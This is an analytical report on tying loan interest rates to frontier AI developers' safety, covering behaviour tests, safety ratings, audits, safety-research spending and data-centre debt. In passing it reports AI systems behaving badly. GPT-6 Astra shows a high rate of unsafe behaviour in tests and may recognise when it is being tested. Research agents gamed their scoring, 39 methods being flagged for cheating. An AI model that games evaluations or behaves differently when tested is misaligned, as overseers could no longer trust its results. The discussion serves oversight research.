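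New tests deal better with both leaks and ageing. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol on the new test, so its skill was evidently not just memory. But the test has only 20 items, so each one moves the score by five points.

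An independent body could choose new tests every year after the loan is signed, but the borrower would then be agreeing to a target without knowing how hard it will be to meet. One remedy is to run last year's model on both the old and new tests. If it failed 12 percent of the old test and 24 percent of the new one, a 6 percent target on the old test would become roughly 12 percent on the new one. This assumes that failure rates scale in proportion. It also requires enough failures on the old test to compare, so the body would have to replace each test before models passed nearly all of it. A labelled loan might not allow the body this much discretion, because the LMA's rules call for a clearly defined KPI with a consistent method and a baseline.

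Scoring a developer against its competitors avoids the need for a fixed target, but the ranking can depend on noise. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference that The Decoder notes is within the margin of error. If a behavior test produced such a gap, a lender that rewarded the higher scorer would be rewarding a difference that could be due to chance. A developer could also keep its rank while every company's models became more dangerous.

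Comparing each new model with the same developer's previous one on identical scenarios would be better. AISI's comparison of Astra with Sol does this, and the gap is too large to be noise with any reasonable number of runs. The comparison still needs an absolute limit, because a model that is slightly better than a dangerous predecessor may also be dangerous.

### Which results could move the price

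Safeguard tests are the only model tests that should earn the developer a discount, and for now they would serve as a secondary KPI. The contract would name an outside testing team, fix its hours, tools and access, and set a minimum score for the model on legitimate requests. The team would choose its own attacks. It would usually find a bypass, so the discount could depend on whether the developer closed it by a deadline and passed a retest.

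Behavior tests are better evidence that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A very low rate of unsafe behavior may mean that the model is safe or that it recognized the test, so it should not earn a discount. A high rate like Astra's is harder to dismiss, even if some of the behavior occurred because the model believed the scenario wasn't real. A high rate should suspend any discount until the developer has explained the result and an outside tester has repeated the test on new scenarios.

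## Can ratings and audits by outside bodies serve as a performance measure?

Few banks employ anyone who can judge a jailbreak test. A lender could leave that judgment to an outside body, either by tying the interest rate to a safety rating or by requiring an audit.

A rating is a grade that combines many indicators, often from public information. In an audit, the auditor examines internal evidence to determine whether a company met stated criteria. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) adds certification, the formal recognition that often follows a successful audit. Ratings of the main developers already exist. A developer can't stop anyone from rating it, but an audit needs its cooperation.

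### How the two main ratings work

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The Institute's staff collect public evidence and send each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the domains they know best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. An A is worth 4.0 points, a C+ 2.3 and a C 2.0.

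SaferAI's ratings cover only published safety frameworks and use the weighted criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied to twelve companies. Because SaferAI publishes the weights, anyone can calculate how much an improvement would raise a company's rating. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) reproduces part of the scheme. One criterion, coverage of the risks described in the research literature, makes up 50 percent of its group. The group makes up 40 percent of its section, and the section makes up 25 percent of the total, so the criterion accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5 percent of the rating. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 50 percent on it, so either could gain up to 2.5 percentage points by revising its published framework to cover those risks better.

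| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall (July 2026) | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only (July 2026) | SaferAI (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% |

Meta came fourth in the July 2026 index with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

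The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same order, but they disagree about how far apart the companies are. The Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave all three a C+ for their safety frameworks. SaferAI's researchers, publishing the same month, gave Google DeepMind only about 60 percent of Anthropic's score.

Five months earlier, the raters disagreed about the order of the companies as well. SaferAI gave Meta 22 percent, Google DeepMind 20 percent and xAI 18 percent. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Google DeepMind third, xAI fourth and Meta fifth. Most of this difference probably reflects the index's wider scope, since its reviewers gave all three companies a D+ for their frameworks.

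The two raters are not independent either. The Future of Life Institute takes the indicators for its safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel does the grading. Agreement between the two therefore gives a lender less assurance than agreement between independent raters would.

A lender might also not want to pay for everything in the index. One indicator is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The index also leaves out much that a lender would want to know. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how well companies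 protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

### What happened when lenders used ratings

Sustainability-linked lending began in April 2017, when the Dutch health technology company Philips signed a 1-billion-euro credit line with 16 banks led by ING. Sustainalytics, a firm that issues ESG ratings, rated Philips, and the interest rate fell if the rating improved and rose if it got worse. Because the loan relied on this rating, neither Philips nor the banks had to create a KPI or hire a verifier.

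The approach was simple, but critics of such loans objected that a rating built from dozens of indicators can rise because a company publishes more, and that the improvement may be unrelated to its most serious problem. Many ESG ratings also measure the risk that sustainability issues pose to the company's finances rather than the damage the company does.

The rater can also change its method. In 2018 Sustainalytics introduced a rating that measures unmanaged risk, so a lower score is better, whereas on its older scale a higher score was better. A contract that rewarded "a higher Sustainalytics score" would then have rewarded more unmanaged risk.

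The best-known study of disagreement among ESG raters, *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), compared six major raters on 924 companies that all six had rated. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

To find out why, the economists sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

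- **measurement**, where raters assess the same thing with different indicators, such as judging labor practices by staff turnover or by the number of lawsuits, accounted for 56 percent;
- **scope**, where one rater includes a subject that another leaves out, accounted for 38 percent;
- **weight**, where raters disagree about how much each subject matters, accounted for 6 percent.

They also found a "rater effect", in which a company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in others. A rater's general impression of a company may therefore influence the company's score in each category.

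A correlation of 0.54 leaves a lot to chance in a loan. Suppose a lender gives a discount to companies with above-median ratings, and that scores follow a bell curve. Two raters with this correlation would put a company on the same side of the median with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.54)/π ≈ 0.68

About one company in three would get the discount under one rater but not the other. Weights explain so little of the disagreement that a common weighting formula would hardly help. Raters would have to agree on what to observe, and AI safety raters have had far less time to do that than ESG raters.

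### How a C+ becomes a C

OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the December 2025 index and 2.28 in July 2026. The Institute's July report lists 2.28 as a C in its grade table but as a C+ in its running text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C. If a loan had required a C+, the parties could have gone to court over which grade applied.

Between the two editions, the Institute added two indicators on current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI's conduct also changed. Its grades rose in two domains, fell in three and stayed the same in one, so nobody can say how much of the 0.03-point drop came from the changes in method.

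A simplified example isolates the effect. Suppose a developer has 2.31 points and changes nothing about its conduct. Its grade for current harms is the plain average of seven indicators and stands at 2.0. The rater then adds two indicators, and the developer gets 1.0 on each. The domain average becomes

(7 × 2.0 + 2 × 1.0)/9 = 1.78

This lowers the score in one of six domains by 0.22 points, so the overall score falls by 0.22/6, or about 0.04, to 2.27. That is below the pass mark of 2.3, so the grade drops from C+ to C. On the 1-billion-dollar loan from the earlier example, the developer pays 1 million dollars more a year.

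The new indicators may well be good ones. The rater has simply learned more about what matters, and the borrower pays for it.

Raters often change their methods. The Future of Life Institute's first index used 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and the next three editions used 33, 35 and 37. SaferAI originally graded companies out of five, as *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes, and later moved to percentages. A rater's method would probably change several times during a five-year loan signed in 2026.

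Even with a fixed method, OpenAI's drop of 0.03 points would be too small to mean much. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, but suppose their overall views of a company typically differ from the average by half a point. The average of seven such views would have a standard error of 0.5/√7, or about 0.19 points, which is about six times the drop.

### The audits that are coming

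An auditor with internal access could check claims that a rater has to take on trust. Lenders to the nuclear industry already seem to value this kind of evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Decker and Rauhut which found that insurers and credit rating agencies increasingly judge nuclear operators on how they govern risk, rather than only on whether they meet the legal minimum. The paper also describes how, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, people in Japan's nuclear industry overlooked uncomfortable facts about safety despite having formal compliance procedures.

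Frontier developers have little experience with audits. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they assessed a score of zero for involving internal auditors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Several arrangements could change this, and for each one a lender should ask which criteria apply, what the auditor can see, who can read the result and who pays.

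Illinois SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028. These are more dependable than voluntary audits because a developer cannot drop them after a bad year. Their value to a lender depends heavily on the criteria. If the auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass. The developer will presumably choose and pay its auditor, as companies do for financial audits. A public summary would have to leave out details that could help attackers, so the loan contract should entitle the lender's verifier to the full report.

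A labelled five-year loan signed today could reward a developer for how it responds to the audit's findings, but not merely for being audited, because the law will require the audit.

California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, which can help a lender find an auditor and check who it is. The 2025 version of the bill also gave people a way to report misconduct by registered auditors. But a registry does not set the scope of an audit, so the lender and developer would still have to agree on the criteria, access, publication and fee.

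**The White House accord** of September 2026 is voluntary. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Since nobody can enforce the accord in court, a signatory has a great deal of freedom to decide the auditor's criteria, access and pay, and what to publish. A loan contract could set all four and give the lender a remedy if the developer broke its promise. This might be one of the more useful things safety-linked debt could do.

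**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see much more than Apollo Research did in its three days with GPT-6 Astra, including models the developer uses internally. That access matters because, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use.

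Some outside evaluators look for whatever seems dangerous instead of auditing against a checklist. They may find more this way, but they cannot easily certify a pass or a fail, so a lender would need them to answer a fixed set of questions as well. The lender would also need them to be free to report without the developer's approval and to have funding that the developer cannot cut off after an unwelcome report.

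**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI within an organization. Its arrangements are the most settled of the five. The auditor reviews internal documents and interviews staff to check for things such as policies, defined responsibilities and a risk assessment process. The company pays the certification body and can publish the certificate while keeping the audit report private. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between.

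Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, so a target of becoming certified would give it a discount for something it had already done. Certification also doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most AI risk management standards predate frontier AI and address narrow systems. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds international standards mature and systematic, but often abstract and slow to keep up with the technology. A certificate could be a reasonable condition for getting the loan, but it is a poor measure for adjusting the interest rate every year.

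### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who hires the auditor matters a great deal. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that under this usual system auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Ambulance response times bunched at 8 minutes in the same way.

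The researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

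The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier to repeat than judging a safety team, but the reliance on judgment gives an AI auditor more room to be lenient.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have already criticized Google DeepMind and OpenAI for paying their outside testers. The Institute's survey now asks companies about any financial or governance ties to each evaluator, and whether the evaluator depends on them commercially. A lender could ask the same questions of anyone who wants to verify a loan's performance measures.

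### Which remedies would work?

Freezing the rating method would prevent the C+ in the example from becoming a C. This is possible in principle with SaferAI, because it publishes its criteria and weights, though someone would have to pay it to keep producing an outdated score. It is hardly possible with the Future of Life Institute's index, because its method consists largely of what seven people think is important, and a contract can't stop their views from changing.

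A better option is to have the rater publish one year's scores under both methods and move the pass mark by the difference. If the developer in the example gets 2.31 under the old method and 2.27 under the new one, its pass mark falls from 2.30 to 2.26. However, this excuses the developer for a weakness that the new indicators have correctly found. Moving the pass mark by the average change across all rated companies would excuse the developer only for what affects everyone.

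The contract could also use the numerical score instead of the letter grade. If the 1 million dollars were spread evenly between 2.0 and 3.0 points, a fall of 0.03 would cost the developer 30,000 dollars. This is a simple way to avoid a sudden jump in cost at a grade boundary, but it doesn't address what the score leaves out.

Using two raters would help somewhat. Suppose each wrongly downgrades a safe developer 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and the interest rate rises only when both downgrade, a mistaken increase happens 4 percent of the time. But requiring both to downgrade also misses more real declines. If each rater detects 80 percent of them, both detect only 64 percent. The gain is also smaller when the raters share evidence, because their errors then tend to be correlated. Averaging two equally noisy scores reduces the typical error by 29 percent if the errors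 are uncorrelated, but by only 13 percent if their correlation is 0.5. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI are therefore not an ideal pair.

Letting the lenders appoint the auditor deals with the problem that Duflo and colleagues studied, because the auditor then has no reason to please the developer in the hope of being hired again. But lenders also have a stake in the result. They earn more when the developer misses a target, and they may not welcome a finding that frightens customers and makes the debt riskier. The contract could reduce both problems by fixing the auditor's fee and term in advance, letting the developer reject a candidate only for a conflict of interest, and requiring a second auditor to recheck a sample of the work. The developer would still have to grant access, and there may be few qualified auditors who have never worked for a frontier developer.

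The last remedy is to reward the developer for fixing the problems an auditor finds, rather than for a good audit result. This would give the developer less reason to prefer a lenient auditor than a target for the number of findings would. The measure is similar to tracking completed corrective actions after an incident, but it can be used before any incident happens.

As with corrective actions, a developer can close a high percentage of findings and still leave the most important one open. The target should therefore require the developer to close every critical finding by a deadline and the auditor to confirm each fix with a new test. The developer would then dispute which findings are critical, so the auditor should classify them under rules the parties agreed on before signing, and the second auditor should check the classification.

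After a year without critical findings, the developer should earn the discount only if the auditor covered an agreed minimum scope and confirmed that earlier fixes still work. If the discount were automatic, the developer would want an audit that covered very little.

Existing safety ratings should not affect the cost of a loan. They can help lenders decide whom to lend to, and a sharp fall could reasonably trigger an extra audit. Closing critical audit findings is a much better KPI, provided the lenders appoint the auditor and the auditor gets internal access. It is harder to game than most alternatives because the developer does not choose the findings. Until auditors settle on common criteria for frontier AI, however, it would probably count as a secondary KPI.

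## Can spending on safety research serve as a performance measure?

Judging a safety finding takes a specialist, but accountants already know how to check most records of spending. These records include the developer's payroll, invoices for outside work and logs of the jobs that ran on its chips. Management controls almost all of this spending, and the total depends much less on luck than an incident count does. A broad spending measure also avoids part of the multitask problem, because the developer gets the same credit whichever safety task it pays for.

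However, a developer gets credit for spending on safety research whether or not the work makes its models safer. The lender also needs a definition of safety research, which the best-known spending promise in AI didn't include.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to research how to control AI systems far more capable than people. According to Fortune (2024), the company promised that over four years this work would receive "20% of the compute we've secured to date". (Compute is computing power.)

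The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never gave it the promised compute. Quartz wrote that OpenAI's leadership reportedly kept turning down the team's requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at 1 to 2 percent, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

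These reports suggest OpenAI fell far short, but the pledge was too vague for anyone to say by how much. One source said OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years or 5 percent a year. If the compute secured by July 2023 provided 100 units a year, the team would get 80 units over four years on the first reading and 20 on the second.

The words "to date" also fixed the base at its 2023 level. If OpenAI's total compute then doubled every year, 20 units would be 20 percent of the total in the first year but only 2.5 percent in the fourth. So a report that the team received 1 to 2 percent doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its pledge unless we know what total that percentage refers to.

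The pledge also had no yearly milestones, so OpenAI could have said in 2024 that most of the compute would come later. After the team no longer existed, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was upholding the commitment. This could be true if safety work by other teams counted, although the announcement had said the compute would support Superalignment. A lender would have needed a contract that specified the base, the amount due each year and the teams whose work qualified.

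### Relabelling

Suppose a developer spends 400 million dollars of its 10 billion dollar research budget on safety, or 4 percent. It then reclassifies 300 million dollars of product security work, such as protecting customers' accounts, as safety research. Its reported safety spending rises to 700 million dollars, or 7 percent, without any new work.

Reaching 7 percent by funding more safety research would cost the developer 300 million dollars a year. In the earlier loan example, meeting the target is worth 1 million dollars a year. That is far too little to pay for the research, but more than enough to pay someone to reclassify other spending as safety research.

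The simplest defense is to recalculate the previous year's figure under the new definition. The share is then 7 percent in both years, which shows no improvement. A verifier could also look at individual projects. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose how they divide their compute and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they classify as non-capabilities work. If a verifier sampled the 700 million dollars in the same way, about 13 of the 30 projects would be product security. The verifier would easily notice relabelling on this scale, but could object only if the contract said that product security didn't count.

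### What counts as safety research?

Many kinds of work are harder to classify than protecting customers' accounts.

| Work | Reason to count it | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | A thief could remove the model's safeguards | The weights are the developer's main commercial asset |
| Running monitors that screen AI agents' actions | They can stop harm | This is an operating cost that grows with use |
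| Training a model to make fewer false claims | False claims can hurt users | Customers would pay for this anyway |
| Studying AI's effects on the economy | The public may benefit | It doesn't make the model safer |

The spending in the last row could be large. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mentions a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying AI's effects on economies and society. If the developer in the example spent that much in a year and counted it as safety research, its share would rise by two percentage points.

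Research that improves both safety and the product is the hardest case. Suppose the original 400 million dollars consists of 150 million for pure safety work, 150 million for work that mainly helps safety but also improves the product, and 100 million for work that helps both equally. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, which leaves a safety share of 1.5 percent. Anthropic counts work that advances both aims equally as capabilities work, which would presumably give 3 percent. A developer that counted everything with some safety benefit would report 4 percent.

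The strict rule is probably best for a loan, because the developer already has a commercial reason to pay for work that improves its product. But the rule would give the developer no credit for safety research that improves the product, which may be the research most likely to reach users.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer a strict definition. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities work than miss actual capabilities work. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which makes sense because their aim is to slow AI progress. A lender could not make the same assumption, since a safety project that uses little compute may still be very valuable.

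### An amount or a share?

A target set as a fixed dollar amount becomes less meaningful as a developer grows. If the research budget doubles from 10 to 20 billion dollars and safety spending rises from 400 to 600 million, the developer spends 50 percent more on safety, but safety's share of the budget falls from 4 to 3 percent. A target of 4 percent would require 800 million dollars.

However, a developer can raise the share of its budget that goes to safety research by shrinking the budget. If it moved 5 billion dollars of model training to a partner's books, its 400 million dollars of safety research would rise from 4 to 8 percent of its budget. Dean and Larsen list the use of external compute among the loopholes that worry them most. Outside estimates such as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which covers the compute that five large developers use, could help a verifier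 check a developer's total compute, but not how much of it goes to safety.

The choice of base also matters when a company reports honestly. In an example disclosure by Dean and Larsen, 64 percent of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and 4 percent to other research. That 4 percent is about 6 percent of all research compute (4/68). Another 4 percent of the company's compute runs the classifiers that check for misuse, so the company could truthfully report a safety share of 4, 6 or 8 percent.

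Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than the whole research category a lender would want to measure.

### What Anthropic discloses

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute during one week in July. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was about 12 percent, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This safety work included alignment (making models behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone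 tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less compute than training the largest models, so safety work may use 6 percent of compute but involve a much larger share of the company's researchers. The figure also covers only one week. A borrower that knew which week would count could schedule its safety experiments for that week, so a loan would need figures for the whole year. Anthropic's plan to publish the measurements regularly and let its embedded evaluators monitor them would help.

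Other people quickly changed the label when they repeated the figures. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6 to 12 percent as compute for "safety monitoring", but most of what Anthropic counted was a different activity.

Spending in dollars is less clear. Anthropic's draft share prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic told investors in the draft that the returns on this spending were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

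*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, uses the public *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on October 26. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of that $5.93 billion was for safety, that would be about $356 million in six months. This is only a guess, because one week may not be typical and the two figures may not cover the same activities.

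A developer may also want its safety spending to look small to investors when it sells shares, and large to lenders when its debt has a spending target. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic downplays its willingness to pay real costs for safety in the filing. Lenders should therefore insist on the same audited figure that shareholders see. Dean and Larsen likewise want compute disclosures to move into financial reports, where false statements carry real liability.

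### Does more spending buy more safety?

Recent experiments with AI agents as researchers suggest that some safety research is getting cheaper too fast for spending to be a good measure of output. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in smaller models, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, proposing and testing training methods and sharing the results.

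For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour, excluding the chips for the experiments, while the human researchers received 150 dollars.

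If a developer replaced 10,000 hours of this human work with the same number of agent hours, its labor cost would fall from $1.5 million to $40,000. The developer would then miss a spending target even if the research improved.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier safety experiment with a smaller difference in cost. Nine agents used about 18,000 dollars of compute and recovered 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. If each researcher worked 40 hours at 150 dollars an hour, their work would cost 12,000 dollars, so the agents recovered about four times as much for 50 percent more.

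Headcount has a similar problem. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That does not mean 45 times as much useful work, but one engineer clearly represents a different amount of work in 2026 than in 2024. Headcount also changes when researchers switch employers. In August 2024, Fortune listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the automated-research study, among the departures from OpenAI. He now works at Anthropic. If both companies had headcount targets, his move would have counted against OpenAI and in favor of Anthropic.

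The comparison between agents and people is limited because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Every fault also had existing benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to research that is hard to check.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer would then be confident in a model that was not safe. If so, the scarce input may be skilled people's time for checking the results, which is a small part of total spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several metrics, including how researchers divide their time. A lender might learn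 more from that metric than from total spending.

### Narrower inputs

A lender could instead count a few kinds of spending that an outsider can confirm. For example, it could count grants to outside researchers, because these appear in the recipient's accounts as well as the developer's. The developer could still inflate the figure by giving researchers credits for its own models. Credits with a list price of 10 million dollars might cost it only 3 million to provide, so the target should count only cash. An independent panel should choose the recipients, since a developer might otherwise avoid funding its critics.

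Computing time for independent evaluators would be more useful. Apollo Research had only three days to examine GPT-6 Astra, and more time would have made its results more informative. The contract should count the chip-hours and days of access that evaluators used. It should also require a record of the requests the developer refused, because the Superalignment team reportedly had a large budget on paper and still could not get chips. Evaluators can check these figures against their own records, but evaluators that depend on the developer for future access may be reluctant to complain.

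A count of published papers would be almost useless as a performance measure, even though a lender could easily check it. The agents in the automated-research study wrote a short paper for every method they proposed, 1,601 in total. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of those methods for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. A target should therefore count only results that an independent team has reproduced. Even then, the developer could choose easy problems. The target also should not require the developer to publish anything that would help attackers.

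### Should spending affect the interest rate?

Total spending on safety research should not earn a discount, because after a year of research there may be little for a verifier to inspect except invoices and papers that the verifier can't judge. Lenders already accept green capital expenditure as a KPI, but that money usually buys something a verifier can inspect, such as a solar plant.

A minimum would be more reasonable. The developer could lose a discount earned on another measure if the share of its research compute used for safety, as defined at signing, fell below an agreed level. Compute is a better basis than salaries because automation is likely to reduce the wage bill first. The minimum should be low enough that the developer can meet it without relabeling other work as safety research.

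Computing time used by independent evaluators is the only spending measure here worth using as a secondary KPI. It is small and fairly easy to check, and it makes safeguard tests and audits more reliable.

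## Who owes the debt behind AI data centres, and which of it could carry safety terms?

The more promising measures, such as closing critical audit findings and giving outside evaluators more computing time, depend on what the developer does. But a developer mostly rents its chips and buildings, and the companies that own them do much of the borrowing.

Anthropic is the best-documented case. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), the company owed $6.2 billion at the end of June 2026, all of it in convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) held by Amazon. It had also signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50 billion six months earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) reports that by November its spending commitments came to roughly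 $900 billion, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. Landlords borrow against the rent, so their lenders depend on Anthropic too, even though a lease is not a loan.

### Who has to repay?

Large technology companies borrow in their own names. Meta issued a $30 billion bond in October 2025, roughly doubling its debt, according to Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026.

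Data-centre builders usually set up a separate company for each site. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies five sites for Anthropic, where these companies borrowed about $15.2 billion. The companies rent the buildings to Fluidstack, a cloud firm that supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Outlook Business reported that in August banks were discussing another $15 billion for an Anthropic-linked data centre in Texas. Cloud firms also borrow through subsidiaries. The borrower in CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for example, is CoreWeave Financing DDTL V.

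Other SPVs buy only chips. Developers owe some debt directly. Some of their shareholders also borrow to invest in them, and the best-known example is SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that has funded part of its stake in OpenAI with short-term loans.

| Who owes the debt | Examples | Typical term | Does the debtor control a model's safety policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Meta, $30 billion; SpaceX, $25 billion | Years to decades | Yes |
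| Data-centre builders | Five Anthropic sites, $15.2 billion | Tied to leases of around ten years | No |
| SPVs that buy chips | Anthropic's chips, $34.5 billion in June 2026 and about $63 billion in October | Tied to five-year leases | No |
| Developers | Anthropic's credit line, up to $15 billion | Five years | Yes |
| Shareholders who borrow | SoftBank | Partly short-term loans | No, though a large shareholder has some influence |

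The amounts for chips and for the credit line are what lenders have promised, and much of that money has not yet changed hands.

### How the June 2026 chip deal works

Anthropic wanted more than one gigawatt of TPUs, AI chips that Google develops with the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI and Communications Today's *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic* describe the arrangement.

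1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows up to $34.5 billion. A unit of the investment firm Apollo puts in another $800 million as equity, which effectively makes it the SPV's owner.
3. The SPV buys the chips. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so that the debt never runs far ahead of the collateral.
4. Anthropic pays rent, and the SPV uses it to pay interest and repay the debt.
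5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom covers what the senior lenders are still missing, up to a reported $29 billion.

The lenders fall into three groups, or tranches. Senior lenders get their money back before junior lenders do.

| Tranche | Size | Interest | Broadcom support |
|---|---|---|---|
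| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The sustainability label is a problem for this SPV because the SPV belongs to Apollo's unit, which presumably has no AI safety strategy that a KPI could match. A subsidiary of Anthropic could probably rely on its parent's safety strategy.

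### Why senior lenders can mostly ignore Anthropic's conduct

Suppose a serious accident drives away Anthropic's customers and Anthropic stops paying rent while all $34.5 billion is outstanding. The table shows what happens at three sale prices for the chips.

| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
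| $18 billion | $12 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $0.5 billion | $29 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

With Broadcom's backing, the senior lenders lose money only if the chips sell for less than $1 billion or Broadcom cannot pay. They would otherwise lose $12 billion in the middle case. Junior lenders start to lose money if the chips sell for less than $34.5 billion, and they lose everything at $30 billion. They might do better if Broadcom took over the lease, but Broadcom can choose a sale instead.

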